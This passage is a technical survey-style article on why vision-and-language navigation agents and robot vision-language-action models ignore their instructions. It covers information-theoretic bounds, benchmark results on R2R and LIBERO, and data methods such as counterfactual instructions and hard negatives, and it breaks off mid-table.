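# Training methods that make language-conditioned agents use their instructions

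## Why do trained agents ignore their instructions?

A language-conditioned agent is a policy, a program that receives observations and an instruction in ordinary language and chooses actions. The instruction may be a route through a simulated house or a short command to a robot arm. Engineers usually train these agents on recorded demonstrations and judge them by how often they complete the task. A high success rate does not show that the agent used the instruction. If every recording that contains a closed drawer ends with the drawer open, an agent can learn to open any closed drawer it sees. It will then pass any test that resembles the recordings, whether or not the instruction mentions a drawer.

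Machine-learning researchers call such a cue a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the correct action in the training data but fails when circumstances change. In the drawer case the cue is the scene itself, and the scene shortcut is the resulting behaviour of doing the task the scene suggests, whatever the instruction says. Engineers instead want grounding, which means using the words of the instruction to pick out objects, places and actions in the current scene, and acting on them. Since the late 2010s researchers have tried to achieve grounding by changing how agents train, for instance by collecting several instructions for the same scene, or by rewriting the training objective to discount whatever the scene already predicts. Judging these methods requires knowing why ordinary training leaves the instruction unused, which information theory explains fairly precisely.

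### A route description and a robot arm

In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), an agent follows a written route description through a building or street scene. Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017) presented an early and influential VLN dataset, Room-to-Room (R2R), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*. Its simulator represents 90 real buildings as panoramic photographs about 2.25 metres apart, and the agent moves between neighbouring viewpoints until it chooses to stop. One instruction takes the agent upstairs, past a piano, through an archway and right at the end of a hallway, then ends with "Wait by the moose antlers hanging on the wall." Crowdworkers wrote 21,567 instructions for 7,189 paths. Each path is the shortest route between two points, which are mostly in different rooms. Anderson and colleagues kept 29 of the buildings out of training so that they could score agents in both familiar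 and unseen buildings.

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a common test for robot arms, with 130 simulated household tasks. A typical instruction is "Open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", and the episode succeeds once the drawer is open and the bowl is inside. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations by people steering the arm remotely. The tasks are grouped into suites. In Spatial, the arm must put one of two identical bowls on a plate, and the instruction identifies the bowl by its position. In Object, each task concerns a different object. In Goal, all ten tasks have the same objects in the same places, and only the goal differs. Long has ten tasks with many steps. Liu and colleagues designed LIBERO to study how robots learn tasks one after another, but researchers now also use it to test vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies that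 build on a pretrained vision-language model and output motor actions.

Agents in both settings typically start from imitation learning, which trains the policy to give the demonstrator's action a high probability at each step. In R2R, the correct action is the next step on the shortest path to the goal. "Teacher forcing" keeps the agent on that path during training, while "student forcing" has it follow actions it samples itself and learn the correct next step from wherever it ends up.

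The basic measure of the result is the success rate, the share of episodes that end in success. In R2R this means stopping within 3 metres of the goal, a threshold that *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still gives as typical. Success weighted by path length (SPL), a measure from Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, also penalises detours:

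SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · dᵢ / max(pᵢ, dᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, dᵢ is the shortest distance from start to goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent scores 0.5 if it always reaches the goal but walks twice the shortest distance, or if it takes the shortest route in half of the episodes and fails in the rest.

Neither number registers whether the agent went the way the instruction described. For that, Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, proposed a measure of path fidelity, normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW). It matches the points of the agent's path Q to those of the reference path R, in order, so that the summed distance between matched points, DTW(R, Q), is as small as possible, and then rescales the sum:

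nDTW = exp(−DTW(R, Q) / (|R| · d))

where |R| is the number of points in the reference path and d is the success threshold. A perfect match scores 1. If the summed distance comes to 3 metres for every reference point, the score is about 0.37. The extra measure is needed because success can stay still while fidelity moves. Ilharco and colleagues trained one agent with a reward for approaching the goal and another with a reward for keeping to the path, and tested both on a variant of R2R with winding routes. Their success rates in unseen buildings were 28.7% and 28.5%, while their nDTW scores were 26.9 and 30.4 out of 100.

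### How little the instruction can add

Write v for the visual observation, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. The conditional entropy H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the instruction once one has seen the scene. The conditional mutual information I(a; ℓ | v) is how much the instruction tells about the action once the scene is known. It is symmetric, so it is also how much the action tells about the instruction:

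I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The inequality holds because H(ℓ | a, v), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene and the action are both known, cannot be negative. In a dataset where the scene nearly determines the instruction, H(ℓ | v) is close to zero, so the instruction adds almost no information about the action beyond what the scene provides.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, carry the argument over to the training loss. The same mutual information equals H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ). The second of these terms is the lowest average imitation loss that any policy with both inputs can reach. The first is the lowest that a vision-only policy, one without the instruction, can reach. If H(ℓ | v) is at most some small number ε, it follows that

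loss(full) ≤ loss(vision-only) ≤ loss(full) + ε

An optimiser that minimises this loss therefore gains at most ε by attending to the words.

If 90% of the demonstrations in a scene carry one instruction and 10% carry another, then H(ℓ | v) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, and the instruction can add at most that much information. A policy that ignores the instruction and always does the common task can succeed in 90% of episodes, provided that the test has the same mixture and the policy has the motor skill. With four equally common instructions, the maximum rises to 2 bits and the best success rate without the instruction falls to 25%. *RoboFollow* (2026), a robot benchmark, uses the same calculation, which it calls "scene entropy", when grouping tasks into shared scenes.

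Two features of data collection keep H(ℓ | v) low. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *LangForce* that each operator performs one task repeatedly in a fixed scene, so a cabinet in view almost always means "open the cabinet". Xu and colleagues add that each demonstration has many frames but only one instruction. Demonstrations with different instructions may begin alike, but they soon diverge, and from then on the image reveals the task.

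The second habit can greatly change an agent's behaviour while barely changing its average loss. Suppose two equally common tasks start from the same scene, and the arm's motion reveals the task after the first tenth of the demonstration. The instruction can reduce the loss by up to one bit per step during that tenth and by nothing afterwards, which averages to at most 0.1 bits per step. But the early steps determine which task the agent carries out, so a policy that guesses there will do the wrong task half the time.

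The bound also explains why varying the wording is not enough. Ten equally common paraphrases of one command, all recorded in one scene, raise H(ℓ | v) to 3.3 bits, but I(a; ℓ | v) stays at zero because the correct action is the same for all ten. The loss depends on the instructions only if they require different actions in the same scene.

The argument shows that a policy can ignore the instruction with little increase in loss, but not that training will produce such a policy. As long as ε is above zero, the policy that uses the words still has the lower loss. Xu and colleagues argue that training will tend towards a vision-only policy because it is simpler, since it drops an input. This is a plausible claim about how neural networks learn, but it isn't part of the derivation and needs to be tested experimentally.

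### Policies trained without the instruction

Lian and colleagues trained a standard VLA with the instruction masked and compared it with the same architecture trained normally. They tested both on 24 tabletop tasks for a humanoid robot from RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark, and on the four LIBERO suites. For LIBERO, they trained on all four suites together. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

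| Test | Instruction masked | Instruction given |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 44.6 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |

Removing the instruction lowers the success rate by about three percentage points on RoboCasa and raises it slightly on Object. The instruction matters much more on Goal, because Liu and colleagues built that suite so that the same scene can go with different tasks. A scene with bowls, a stove and a drawer may be paired with "put bowl in drawer" or "put bowl on stove", and the policy can't tell from the image which one is wanted. Goal has ten tasks in one layout, so a policy that always performed the same task would succeed in 10% of episodes, which is almost exactly what the masked policy achieved. In the other three suites, according to Lian and colleagues, each visual scene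 corresponds to a single task, so a policy can identify the task from the layout alone.

These numbers show that the instruction is redundant in most of these tests. They are sometimes taken to show that a policy trained with instructions disregards them, but the 97.4% on Goal is evidence against so general a claim, because ordinary imitation learning produced a policy that used the instruction in the scenes where the training data made it necessary. It is still unknown whether such a policy would obey an unexpected instruction in a scene that had only ever appeared with one task. The training loss does not measure this, because no such case occurs in the data.

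Lian and colleagues also tested policies on BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two collections of recordings from real robots in varied surroundings. The masked policy reached an action loss of 0.13, against 0.08 with the instruction. The masked loss is more than 60% higher, so the instruction evidently carried some information in these data, although Lian and colleagues call the two losses comparable. When they moved the policies to SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the recordings, the masked policy succeeded in close to 0% of episodes, while the ordinary one succeeded in 55.2%. Whatever visual regularities the masked policy had used in place of the instruction during training no longer worked in the new surroundings.

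The pattern predates VLAs. *Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018) retrained the original R2R agent with one input at a time replaced by zeros. The agent was a small recurrent network whose success rates are now only of historical interest, but the comparison shaped later work. With student forcing, the agent without language succeeded in 30.6% of episodes in familiar buildings, against 38.6% for the full agent, so vision alone recovered most of the performance. In unseen buildings, the figures were 13.3% and 21.8%, while a baseline that picks a random direction and walks forward succeeded in 16.3% of episodes. The vision-only agent had apparently memorised what tends to happen in particular houses, which didn't help it elsewhere.

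With teacher forcing, the agent with language but no vision succeeded in 22.1% of episodes in unseen buildings, compared with 19.6% for the full agent. Without seeing any landmarks, it could follow the turns in the instruction and use regularities in the recorded paths and a signal for when the way ahead was blocked. An agent given only its own previous action and that signal still reached 17.1%. Thomason and colleagues recommended reporting vision-only and language-only baselines with every new result, because a comparison with random behaviour makes a weak agent look as though it has solved the task.

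### Sensitivity and held-out success

A remedy for the scene shortcut can improve instruction sensitivity, held-out performance, or both. Instruction sensitivity is how much the agent's actions change when the instruction changes but the scene stays the same. Held-out performance is success on scenes, instructions or combinations absent from training. Either can rise without the other, so better held-out performance isn't necessarily caused by greater instruction sensitivity.

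An agent might respond to the words "put the bowl in the drawer" by replaying a memorised movement towards the spot where the bowl stood during training. Its sensitivity is high, because another training instruction makes it replay another movement, but it misses the bowl if the bowl has been moved. It uses the instruction only as a label, so any distinct string would work as well. Liu and colleagues found that they could replace the instructions in LIBERO Long with strings such as "Task 5" without a statistically significant change in how well their policy learned. They suggest that the sentence representations served only to tell the tasks apart. Another possibility is that the scenes already distinguished the tasks and the policy had little need for either kind of string, since the masked policy in later work by Lian and colleagues scored 86% on the same suite.

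Conversely, held-out success can rise without the policy using its instruction any more than before. Lian and colleagues note that when a scene holds only one plausible target, most VLAs can succeed mainly through manipulation skill. Training that improves the grasp, or makes vision more robust to new lighting, will then raise held-out success.

*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements that correspond to both cases. They come from two tests in LIBERO-PRO, an altered version of LIBERO. The first swaps the positions of objects without changing the instruction, and the second changes the instruction to name a different object but keeps the scene the same. The VLA π0 scored 0% on both tests throughout. Its successor π0.5 scored 20%, 17% and 38% on the Spatial, Object and Goal suites when objects were moved, but no more than 1% when the instruction changed. A policy trained with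 LangForce, which rewards actions for revealing information about the instruction that the scene doesn't already provide, scored 48%, 10% and 11% on the same suites when the instruction changed, and 11%, 10% and 4% when objects were moved. Xu and colleagues suggest that pushing the policy to depend on language may have suppressed the visual cues it needs when the layout changes.

That explanation is a conjecture, and the comparison is not controlled. π0.5 and the LangForce policy differ in architecture and pretraining data as well as in their objective, and Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival method. The changed-instruction score is also an imperfect measure of sensitivity to instructions, because it requires the arm to complete a task it was never trained on. A failed episode may mean that the arm moved the usual object, or that it reached for the named one and dropped it. Only a record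 of which object the arm approached can distinguish the two.

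## Does it help to pair each scene with several instructions?

If the instruction adds little because each scene comes with a single task, the most direct remedy is to give each scene more tasks. This raises H(ℓ | v), the upper limit on what the instruction can add. Researchers have collected new demonstrations in old scenes, rebalanced existing recordings so that the scene no longer predicts the task, and synthesised counterfactual instructions (ones that someone could have given in a recorded scene but did not) with matching actions. Adding tasks to each scene has worked in several small, controlled experiments, but the one attempt to extend it to dozens of robot-arm tasks produced very little improvement.

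### New tasks in the LIBERO layouts

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) listed other tasks the arm could do with the objects already on the table in three LIBERO suites. They discarded the tasks that the simulator showed to be impossible, which left 59 new ones. Each new task starts from the same state as an original task and differs only in its instruction. Hou and Zhao then ran π0.5 for 20 episodes on each new task and on each of the 40 original ones.

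| Tasks | Number of tasks | Successful episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO tasks | 40 | 750 of 800 | 93.8% |
| All new tasks | 59 | 253 of 1,180 | 21.4% |
| New: move a different object | 38 | 223 of 760 | 29.3% |
| New: use a different destination | 13 | 0 of 260 | 0% |
| New: take the other of two similar objects | 5 | 11 of 100 | 11.0% |
| New: open a drawer | 3 | 19 of 60 | 31.7% |

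When the instruction named the stove instead of the plate as the destination, π0.5 failed in all 260 episodes. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from zero to about 1.4%. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of the same design, and also describes VLAs that fall back on the tasks they were trained on in a scene.

Hou and Zhao conclude that current VLAs "largely ignore language instructions", but the success rate of 21.4% on new tasks means that the instruction had some effect, since a policy that always carried out the original task would have failed nearly all of them. The effect varied greatly between suites, with success on 37.7% of episodes in Object, 30.0% in Goal and 5.9% in Spatial. The number of training instructions per layout does not fully explain these differences, because Goal has ten training tasks in one layout and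 each Object layout has only one, yet success was higher in Object. Hou and Zhao suggest that π0.5 succeeds when a new instruction happens to resemble something in its training data. In Object, for instance, the arm may have learned to pick up the newly named item in a different layout.

The arm's success rate was zero for new destinations. Hou and Zhao recorded only success or failure, so their results don't show whether the arm went to the usual destination or headed for the new one and dropped the object.

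### Training on the new tasks

To find out whether better data would help, Hou and Zhao wrote scripts that steered the simulated arm through 16 of the new tasks, and recorded the runs as demonstrations. They fine-tuned π0.5 on various mixtures of these and the original demonstrations, then tested it on the new tasks it had been trained on.

| Training tasks | Test tasks | Test episodes | Before | After |
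|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | the same 1 | 10 | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 new, 1 original | the 5 new | 50 | 0% | 28% |
| 5 new, 40 original | the 5 new | 50 | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new | the same 16 | 80 | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 new, 40 original | the 16 new | 80 | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The 90% in the first row is very weak evidence that the policy uses language. When the fine-tuning data contain only one task, H(ℓ | v) is zero again, so a policy can score highly by performing that task regardless of the instruction. Hou and Zhao attribute the result to memorisation. They could have checked this by giving the retrained policy the original instruction in the same layout and seeing whether it returned to the original task, but they don't report doing so. The result does show that the arm can physically perform the task.

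The move from 0% to 28% is better evidence, because the policy had to distinguish several tasks. The policy succeeded in 14 of 50 episodes. If the episodes are independent, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 16% to 43%, so the gain is real but its size is uncertain. The arm succeeded in 60% of episodes when it had to tell two similar objects apart and in 10% to 40% on the other four tasks, but ten episodes per task are too few to rank the tasks reliably.

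Adding all 40 original tasks reduced the score on the five new ones to 2 successes in 50. The interval here is roughly 0.5% to 14%, which doesn't overlap with the one for 28%, so this drop is also unlikely to be chance. Hou and Zhao call it dilution and take it as a sign that the model struggles to learn many instructions at once. A simpler explanation is that each demonstration of a new task came up roughly a seventh as often, because both runs lasted 200,000 training steps but the original tasks increased the dataset from 300 demonstrations to about 2,000. Most of the original tasks also have their own layout, so the instruction was again redundant in most of the enlarged dataset. Oversampling the new tasks would help separate these effects from a limit on what the model can learn.

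On the full set of 59 new tasks, the policy trained on 45 tasks scored 22.8% and the one trained on 56 scored 20.4%, compared with 21.4% before the extra training. These differences could easily be noise, so the added demonstrations did almost nothing for instructions outside the training set. Performance on the original tasks fell from 93.8% to 89.5% and 85.5%, respectively. This is discouraging for cheap data collection, but Hou and Zhao trained only a small set of added weights on a single graphics card, and the result may not hold for a model trained on such data throughout pretraining.

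### Rebalancing recordings from many laboratories

Policies trained on large robot datasets can neglect language even though the datasets contain thousands of instructions. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trace the problem to how researchers assemble these datasets. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection, pools more than a million recordings from many laboratories. Each laboratory contributed a sub-dataset with its own robot, room and camera position, and usually fewer than ten tasks. Of the 182,158 distinct tasks in the collection, only 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset. A policy can therefore narrow down the task by recognising the laboratory from the background. When Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from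 a different sub-dataset.

They describe two properties that create this false link. One is low diversity within each sub-dataset, and the other is a large gap between sub-datasets, which they call fragmentation. To see how the two interact, take two sub-datasets of equal size, and let t be the task and c the camera viewpoint. Suppose that t and c vary independently within each sub-dataset, but that the two have no task and no viewpoint in common. The viewpoint then always reveals which sub-dataset a recording belongs to, and the mutual information I(t; c) is exactly 1 bit. Xing and colleagues divide this by the average entropy of task and viewpoint to obtain a normalised measure of the link:

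2 · I(t; c) / (H(t) + H(c)) = 4 / (D + 4)

Here D is the sum of four entropies, those of the task and the viewpoint in each sub-dataset. With one task and one viewpoint per sub-dataset, D is 0 and the measure of the link is 1, its maximum. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, every entropy is 2 bits, D is 8, and the measure falls to a third. But I(t; c) is still 1 bit, so variety reduces the share of information that leaks without reducing the amount. Since H(t | c) = H(t) − I(t; c), only overlap between the sub-datasets can restore that last bit of uncertainty for the instruction to resolve.

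Xing and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the link that shrinks to zero once the sub-datasets share all their tasks and viewpoints. Their proof assumes that shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets, and the limit fails without that condition. Suppose both sub-datasets contain tasks A and B and viewpoints X and Y. In the first, 90% of recordings show A and 90% use X, while in the second, 90% show B and 90% use Y. The sub-datasets share every task and viewpoint, but the viewpoint still carries about 0.32 bits of information about the task. In practice, adding a few recordings of the missing combinations won't break the link if the old pairings remain much more common.

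To test the account, Xing and colleagues built pairs of sub-datasets from LIBERO Spatial. In each pair, one sub-dataset showed the bowl in one set of positions and from one range of camera angles, while the other used different positions and angles. They trained two VLAs, the small MiniVLA and the larger π0, along with a purely visual policy, then tested them on bowl positions from one sub-dataset seen from the camera angles of the other. When the camera ranges were narrow and far apart, all three policies scored zero on these swapped pairings. They began to succeed when the ranges were wider or closer together. A greater variety of bowl positions helped the two VLAs but not the purely visual policy.

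These simulations show that the structure of the data can create or remove a viewpoint shortcut. They are weaker evidence about whether policies use instructions, because Xing and colleagues removed the second bowl from each scene. A policy could then find the right target without reading the instruction, and the purely visual policy succeeded in some conditions.

Variety can also do harm. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, MiniVLA's success on swapped pairings fell to zero. The extra viewpoints had only made it easier for the policy to identify each task from its viewpoint.

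An experiment with a real arm tests instruction use more directly. Xing and colleagues placed a tissue bag and a snack bag on a table. They recorded 20 demonstrations of moving the tissue bag, all from the left camera, and 20 of moving the snack bag, all from the right camera. They fine-tuned π0 on these demonstrations, then told it to move each bag while using the camera from the other bag's demonstrations. Human raters scored each episode 1 if the arm clearly did the task that camera had shown in the demonstrations, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, and 0.5 if they could not tell.

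| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success from the swapped camera |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object, recorded from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus artificial views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The demonstrations for the second row did not include the tissue bag recorded from the right or the snack bag recorded from the left. Adding the third object paired each camera with two instructions, so the camera no longer determined the task. The shortcut score, a direct measure of instruction sensitivity that few of these studies provide, fell to zero. With ten episodes per condition, each rate rests on roughly 20 episodes, which is enough to separate 75% from 20% but not from 55%. The third object also added demonstrations, so some of the higher success rate may come from extra practice.

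The artificial views in the last row came from a model that redraws a photograph from another angle. Xing and colleagues tried a similar method for objects, cutting them out of one set of images and pasting them into the other. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. They have not tried either method on a dataset as large as Open X-Embodiment.

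### Synthetic routes for navigation

Image editing can change which scenes go with an instruction, but it cannot supply actions for a task that nobody performed. Navigation researchers solved this early by using a simulator, which can compute a route between any two points in a building. R2R has more than 200,000 possible paths, and its training instructions cover only a small fraction of them. A speaker model, which generates an instruction from a path, can label the rest. The agent then sees several routes that pass through the same hallway but leave by different doors, each with its own instruction.

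Fu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Vision-and-Language Navigation via Adversarial Path Sampler*, observed that randomly chosen paths soon stop being useful. In their experiments the success rate of a simple agent levelled off after about 60% of the random paths. They replaced random choice with a second network, the adversarial path sampler, which looks for paths that the agent handles badly. Training alternates between the two:

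1. The sampler walks through a training building and produces a batch of paths, which the simulator replaces with the shortest routes between the same endpoints.
2. A fixed speaker model writes an instruction for each path.
3. The agent tries to follow the instructions, and its imitation loss measures how badly it does.
4. The agent updates its weights to lower the loss, while the sampler updates its own to raise it.

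Because the choice of a path is not differentiable, the sampler is trained by reinforcement learning, with the agent's loss as its reward. Fu and colleagues trained the agent on all the paths sampled this way, then on the original human instructions. They compared this with using an equal number of random paths, about 17,000, for three agents of the period. The success rates in unseen validation buildings were as follows.

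| Agent | No added paths | Random paths | Adversarial paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 22.6% | 24.2% |
| Speaker-Follower | 29.9% | 36.1% | 38.8% |
| RCM | 35.0% | 45.6% | 47.7% |

The scores come from an early generation of small recurrent agents, but the comparison is still informative. For the two stronger agents, most of the improvement came from adding paths at all, and choosing them adversarially added another two or three percentage points. On the separate test buildings, adversarially chosen paths beat random ones by only 0.6 to 1.5 points.

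Fu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents relied more on their instructions. They report success rates and distances, with no vision-only baseline and no test that changes the instruction while keeping the starting point the same. The agents may have improved only because they saw more of the buildings. The sampler is also rewarded for raising the agent's loss, which is high when a path is hard to follow but also when the speaker has described it wrongly, so it could end up collecting bad instructions. The gains suggest that this was not a serious problem here, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

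### Counterfactual instructions for recorded robots

A robot that has driven down a real corridor has no simulator to show what would have happened if it had turned left. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, found a way to add such alternatives to existing recordings. They use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, to propose what the robot could have done. A simple policy then supplies the movement. The procedure has five steps:

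1. A program divides each recording into segments and gives each one an atomic command that describes its motion: turn left, turn right, adjust left, adjust right, go forward or stop. It computes these from the recorded actions alone.
2. The vision-language model looks at frames from the recording and writes "hindsight" instructions for what the robot actually did. In a second pass it rejects those that contradict the atomic commands.
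3. The boundaries between segments serve as decision points. The model receives the image at each one, along with the existing instructions and commands, and selects a point where the robot could have done something else. It writes an instruction for the alternative, such as following the left wall, and names the atomic command that would begin it.
4. An atomic policy, trained on the segments from the first step, takes the image and the atomic command and produces an action chunk, a short sequence of movements.
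5. The new instruction and the action chunk join the dataset as an alternative ending that branches off from the original recording.

The atomic policy makes this feasible because learning to turn left on command is much easier than learning to follow free-form instructions. The vision-language model translates each free-form instruction into a simple command once, during data preparation, and the final policy learns to map the instruction directly to movement. However, the robot never took the alternative route, so the data contain no images of what it would have seen after the turn.

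Glossop and colleagues justify the method with a lower bound on I(a; ℓ | v), which complements the upper bound H(ℓ | v). Let m be the atomic command. Since a program can compute m from the action a, m cannot tell more about the instruction than a does. It follows that

I(a; ℓ | v) ≥ I(m; ℓ | v) = H(m | v) − H(m | ℓ, v)

The first term grows when the same image is paired with many different commands, and the second stays small when each instruction clearly implies one command. If three commands are equally common at a junction and each instruction identifies one of them, the instruction carries at least log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of information about the command. If the data contain only the turn the robot made, the bound is zero.

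But this bound concerns the statistical link between words and movements in the training data, so a false instruction can satisfy it. If the vision-language model writes "go to the sofa on the left" where there is no sofa, the sentence still predicts a left turn and raises the mutual information. A policy could learn from such data to respond to "left" and ignore "sofa". Accurate labels are therefore important, and Glossop and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labelling is imperfect and that its quality varies with the model and the prompts.

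To test what the counterfactual labels contribute, Glossop and colleagues fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter model twice on the same recordings of mobile robots. The "standard VLA" received only the hindsight labels, while "CounterfactualVLA" also received the counterfactual ones. They tested both on real robots in an office hallway, a kitchen area and a park, using 27 instructions five times each. They report a 53% success rate for CounterfactualVLA, 27 percentage points higher than for the standard VLA. However, their results for the individual instructions give overall rates of 50% for CounterfactualVLA and 17% for the standard VLA.

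| Type of instruction | Hindsight labels only | With counterfactual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Go to a named object | 7 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| Keep moving along or between structures | 2 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Move to a place described relative to something else | 14 of 45 | 17 of 45 |
| All | 23 of 135 | 68 of 135 |

The gain is large on either set of totals, and the comparison is cleaner than most in this field because only the labels differ. A much smaller network trained on the same counterfactual data succeeded 44 times in 135, nearly twice as often as the standard VLA, which also suggests that the data is the main cause. Using the components without retraining was far less effective. The robot succeeded 26 times when a vision-language model chose atomic commands during the drive and the atomic policy carried them out. Glossop and colleagues suggest that labelling recordings afterwards is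 easier because the model can pick the moments where a sensible alternative exists.

The individual results also give a rough check of whether the policies responded to their instructions. Indoors, each area had three instructions that named different objects. If the objects stayed in the same places, a policy that ignored the instruction could reach the right one in at most a third of the episodes. CounterfactualVLA succeeded in 21 of 30 and the standard VLA in 5 of 30, so the counterfactual labels evidently made the robot respond to the name of the object. The evidence is much weaker for opposite directions, which were tested with three pairs of instructions that sent the robot to the left or the right of the same chair, pole or pillar. A policy that always passed on one side would be right half the time, and CounterfactualVLA succeeded in only 13 of 30 episodes. The standard VLA succeeded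 in 12, ten of them at the pillar, where it succeeded every time on both sides. Glossop and colleagues describe this policy as largely ignoring language, so the pillar result is strange and may be an error in their table.

They also applied the method to a robot arm, using recordings from the Bridge dataset. On six tasks with only the necessary objects on the table, the policy with counterfactual labels succeeded in 35 of 60 episodes and the standard one in 32. With other objects added as distractors, the individual results add up to 32 and 19, though Glossop and colleagues print 35 for the first total. One would expect a larger gap with distractors if the counterfactual labels improved the use of the instruction and not the arm's general skill, because the instruction matters more when there are several things to pick up. In the cluttered scenes, the standard policy put a mushroom on the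 plate in 8 of 10 episodes when told to, but never put it in the pot or on the cloth. A policy that put the mushroom on the plate regardless of the instruction would produce this pattern. The policy with counterfactual labels succeeded 8 times with the pot, twice with the cloth and 4 times with the plate.

### The same instruction in different scenes

Pairing each scene with several instructions makes a policy use the instruction, but the policy does not have to look for the object it names. In LIBERO Goal, a policy cannot do well without the instruction, but each instruction nearly always goes with the same movement because the bowl and the stove barely move between demonstrations. A policy can therefore take the instruction shortcut, in which it uses the instruction to recall a memorised place or movement without locating the named object in the current scene.

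In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in π0.5. They changed the layouts or instructions of LIBERO tasks and compared the arm's movements with those it was trained on. In 69% of 381 episodes, it carried out the original task, a different training task or a mixture of the two. In LIBERO-Goal, it often switched to another of the ten training tasks, so the new instructions influenced what it did, but it repeated a trained movement instead of making the required one.

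The missing quantity is I(a; v | ℓ), the counterpart of I(a; ℓ | v). It measures how much information the scene adds about the action once the instruction is known. If "put the bowl on the stove" always requires the same movement, this quantity is close to zero, however many other instructions share the layout. Chen and colleagues argue that the training data must also contain the same instruction in visibly different scenes that require different actions. Hou and Zhao's added demonstrations do not provide this, since every new task keeps its original layout. The recordings CAST uses come much closer, because a robot told to move along a wall has to steer differently in each corridor.

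## Can agents learn from instructions that do not match the path?

Every method so far needs a correct action for each new instruction, which a person has to demonstrate or a program has to compute. Mismatched pairs are much easier to make, because anyone with a dataset of routes can attach an instruction to the wrong route. An agent can't learn by imitating such a pair, since it doesn't show what the agent should have done. Researchers have instead used mismatches to train models that judge whether an instruction fits a path, to find demonstrations with wrong labels, and to teach agents to report that they can't carry out an instruction. The clearest gains have come from cleaning up demonstrations.

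### Why random mismatches are too easy

A matching model takes an instruction and a path and scores how well they fit. Huang, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-modal Discriminative Model for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, trained one on R2R, using the human-written pairs as matches. To make mismatches, they kept the instruction and changed the path in one of three ways:

- Path substitution uses another path from the same building.
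- A random walk has the same length as the original and shares its start or its end, but its other end is far away. A companion paper, *Transferable Representation Learning in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Huang, Jain and colleagues, 2019), sets the threshold at 5 metres.
- Partial reordering keeps the first and last viewpoints and shuffles the ones between.

The measure is AUC, the probability that the model scores a random matching instruction and path above a random mismatched pair, so guessing gives 50%. A model trained only on substituted paths reached 83% on other substituted paths but 64.5% on random walks and reordered paths. It could usually detect a substitution from the first or last location alone, because an instruction that begins "Exit the bedroom" can't describe a path that starts in a bathroom. This is another shortcut, since the model can detect these mismatches without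 using the middle of the instruction.

Easy mismatches were still useful as a first step. Training on all three kinds together gave an AUC of 72.0%, while starting with substitutions before moving to the other two gave 76.2%. Huang and colleagues then initialized a navigation agent with the model's weights. Its success rate in unseen buildings rose from 36.0% to 39.1%, but its SPL fell from 29.0 to 26.8, so it reached more goals by less direct routes. They did not test whether the agent responded more to a changed instruction.

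### Editing the instruction as well as the path

Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, pointed out that changing only the path may not teach a model to recognise a faulty instruction. They edited both paths and instructions to produce hard negatives, mismatched pairs that differ from a matching pair in only a small detail.

Suppose a route passes through five viewpoints: A in a bedroom, B and C in a hallway, D beside a sofa and E at the foot of some stairs. The instruction is "Exit the bedroom and turn left. Walk past the sofa. Wait by the stairs." The six edits could change this route-instruction pair as follows.

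| Edit | Result on the sample route |
|---|---|
| Direction swap | "Exit the bedroom and turn right. Walk past the sofa. Wait by the stairs." |
| Entity swap | "Exit the bedroom and turn left. Walk past the stairs. Wait by the sofa." |
| Phrase swap | "Walk past the sofa. Exit the bedroom and turn left. Wait by the stairs." |
| Path reversal | E–D–C–B–A |
| Random walk | A–B–F–G–H, which leaves the hallway for the kitchen |
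| Viewpoint swap | A–B–J–D–E, where J is in a study off the hallway |

A phrase swap can also delete or repeat part of the instruction. The random walk keeps the first or last two viewpoints and redraws the rest, changing the number of steps by at most one.

Zhao and colleagues tested the model on 1,700 unedited instructions, some written by people and some generated by two speaker models. They counted the human-written instructions as good, and a generated one as good if two out of three people reached the goal by following it. The model had to score good instructions above poor ones.

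| Edits used in training | AUC on unedited instructions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.7% |
| Path only | 69.4% |
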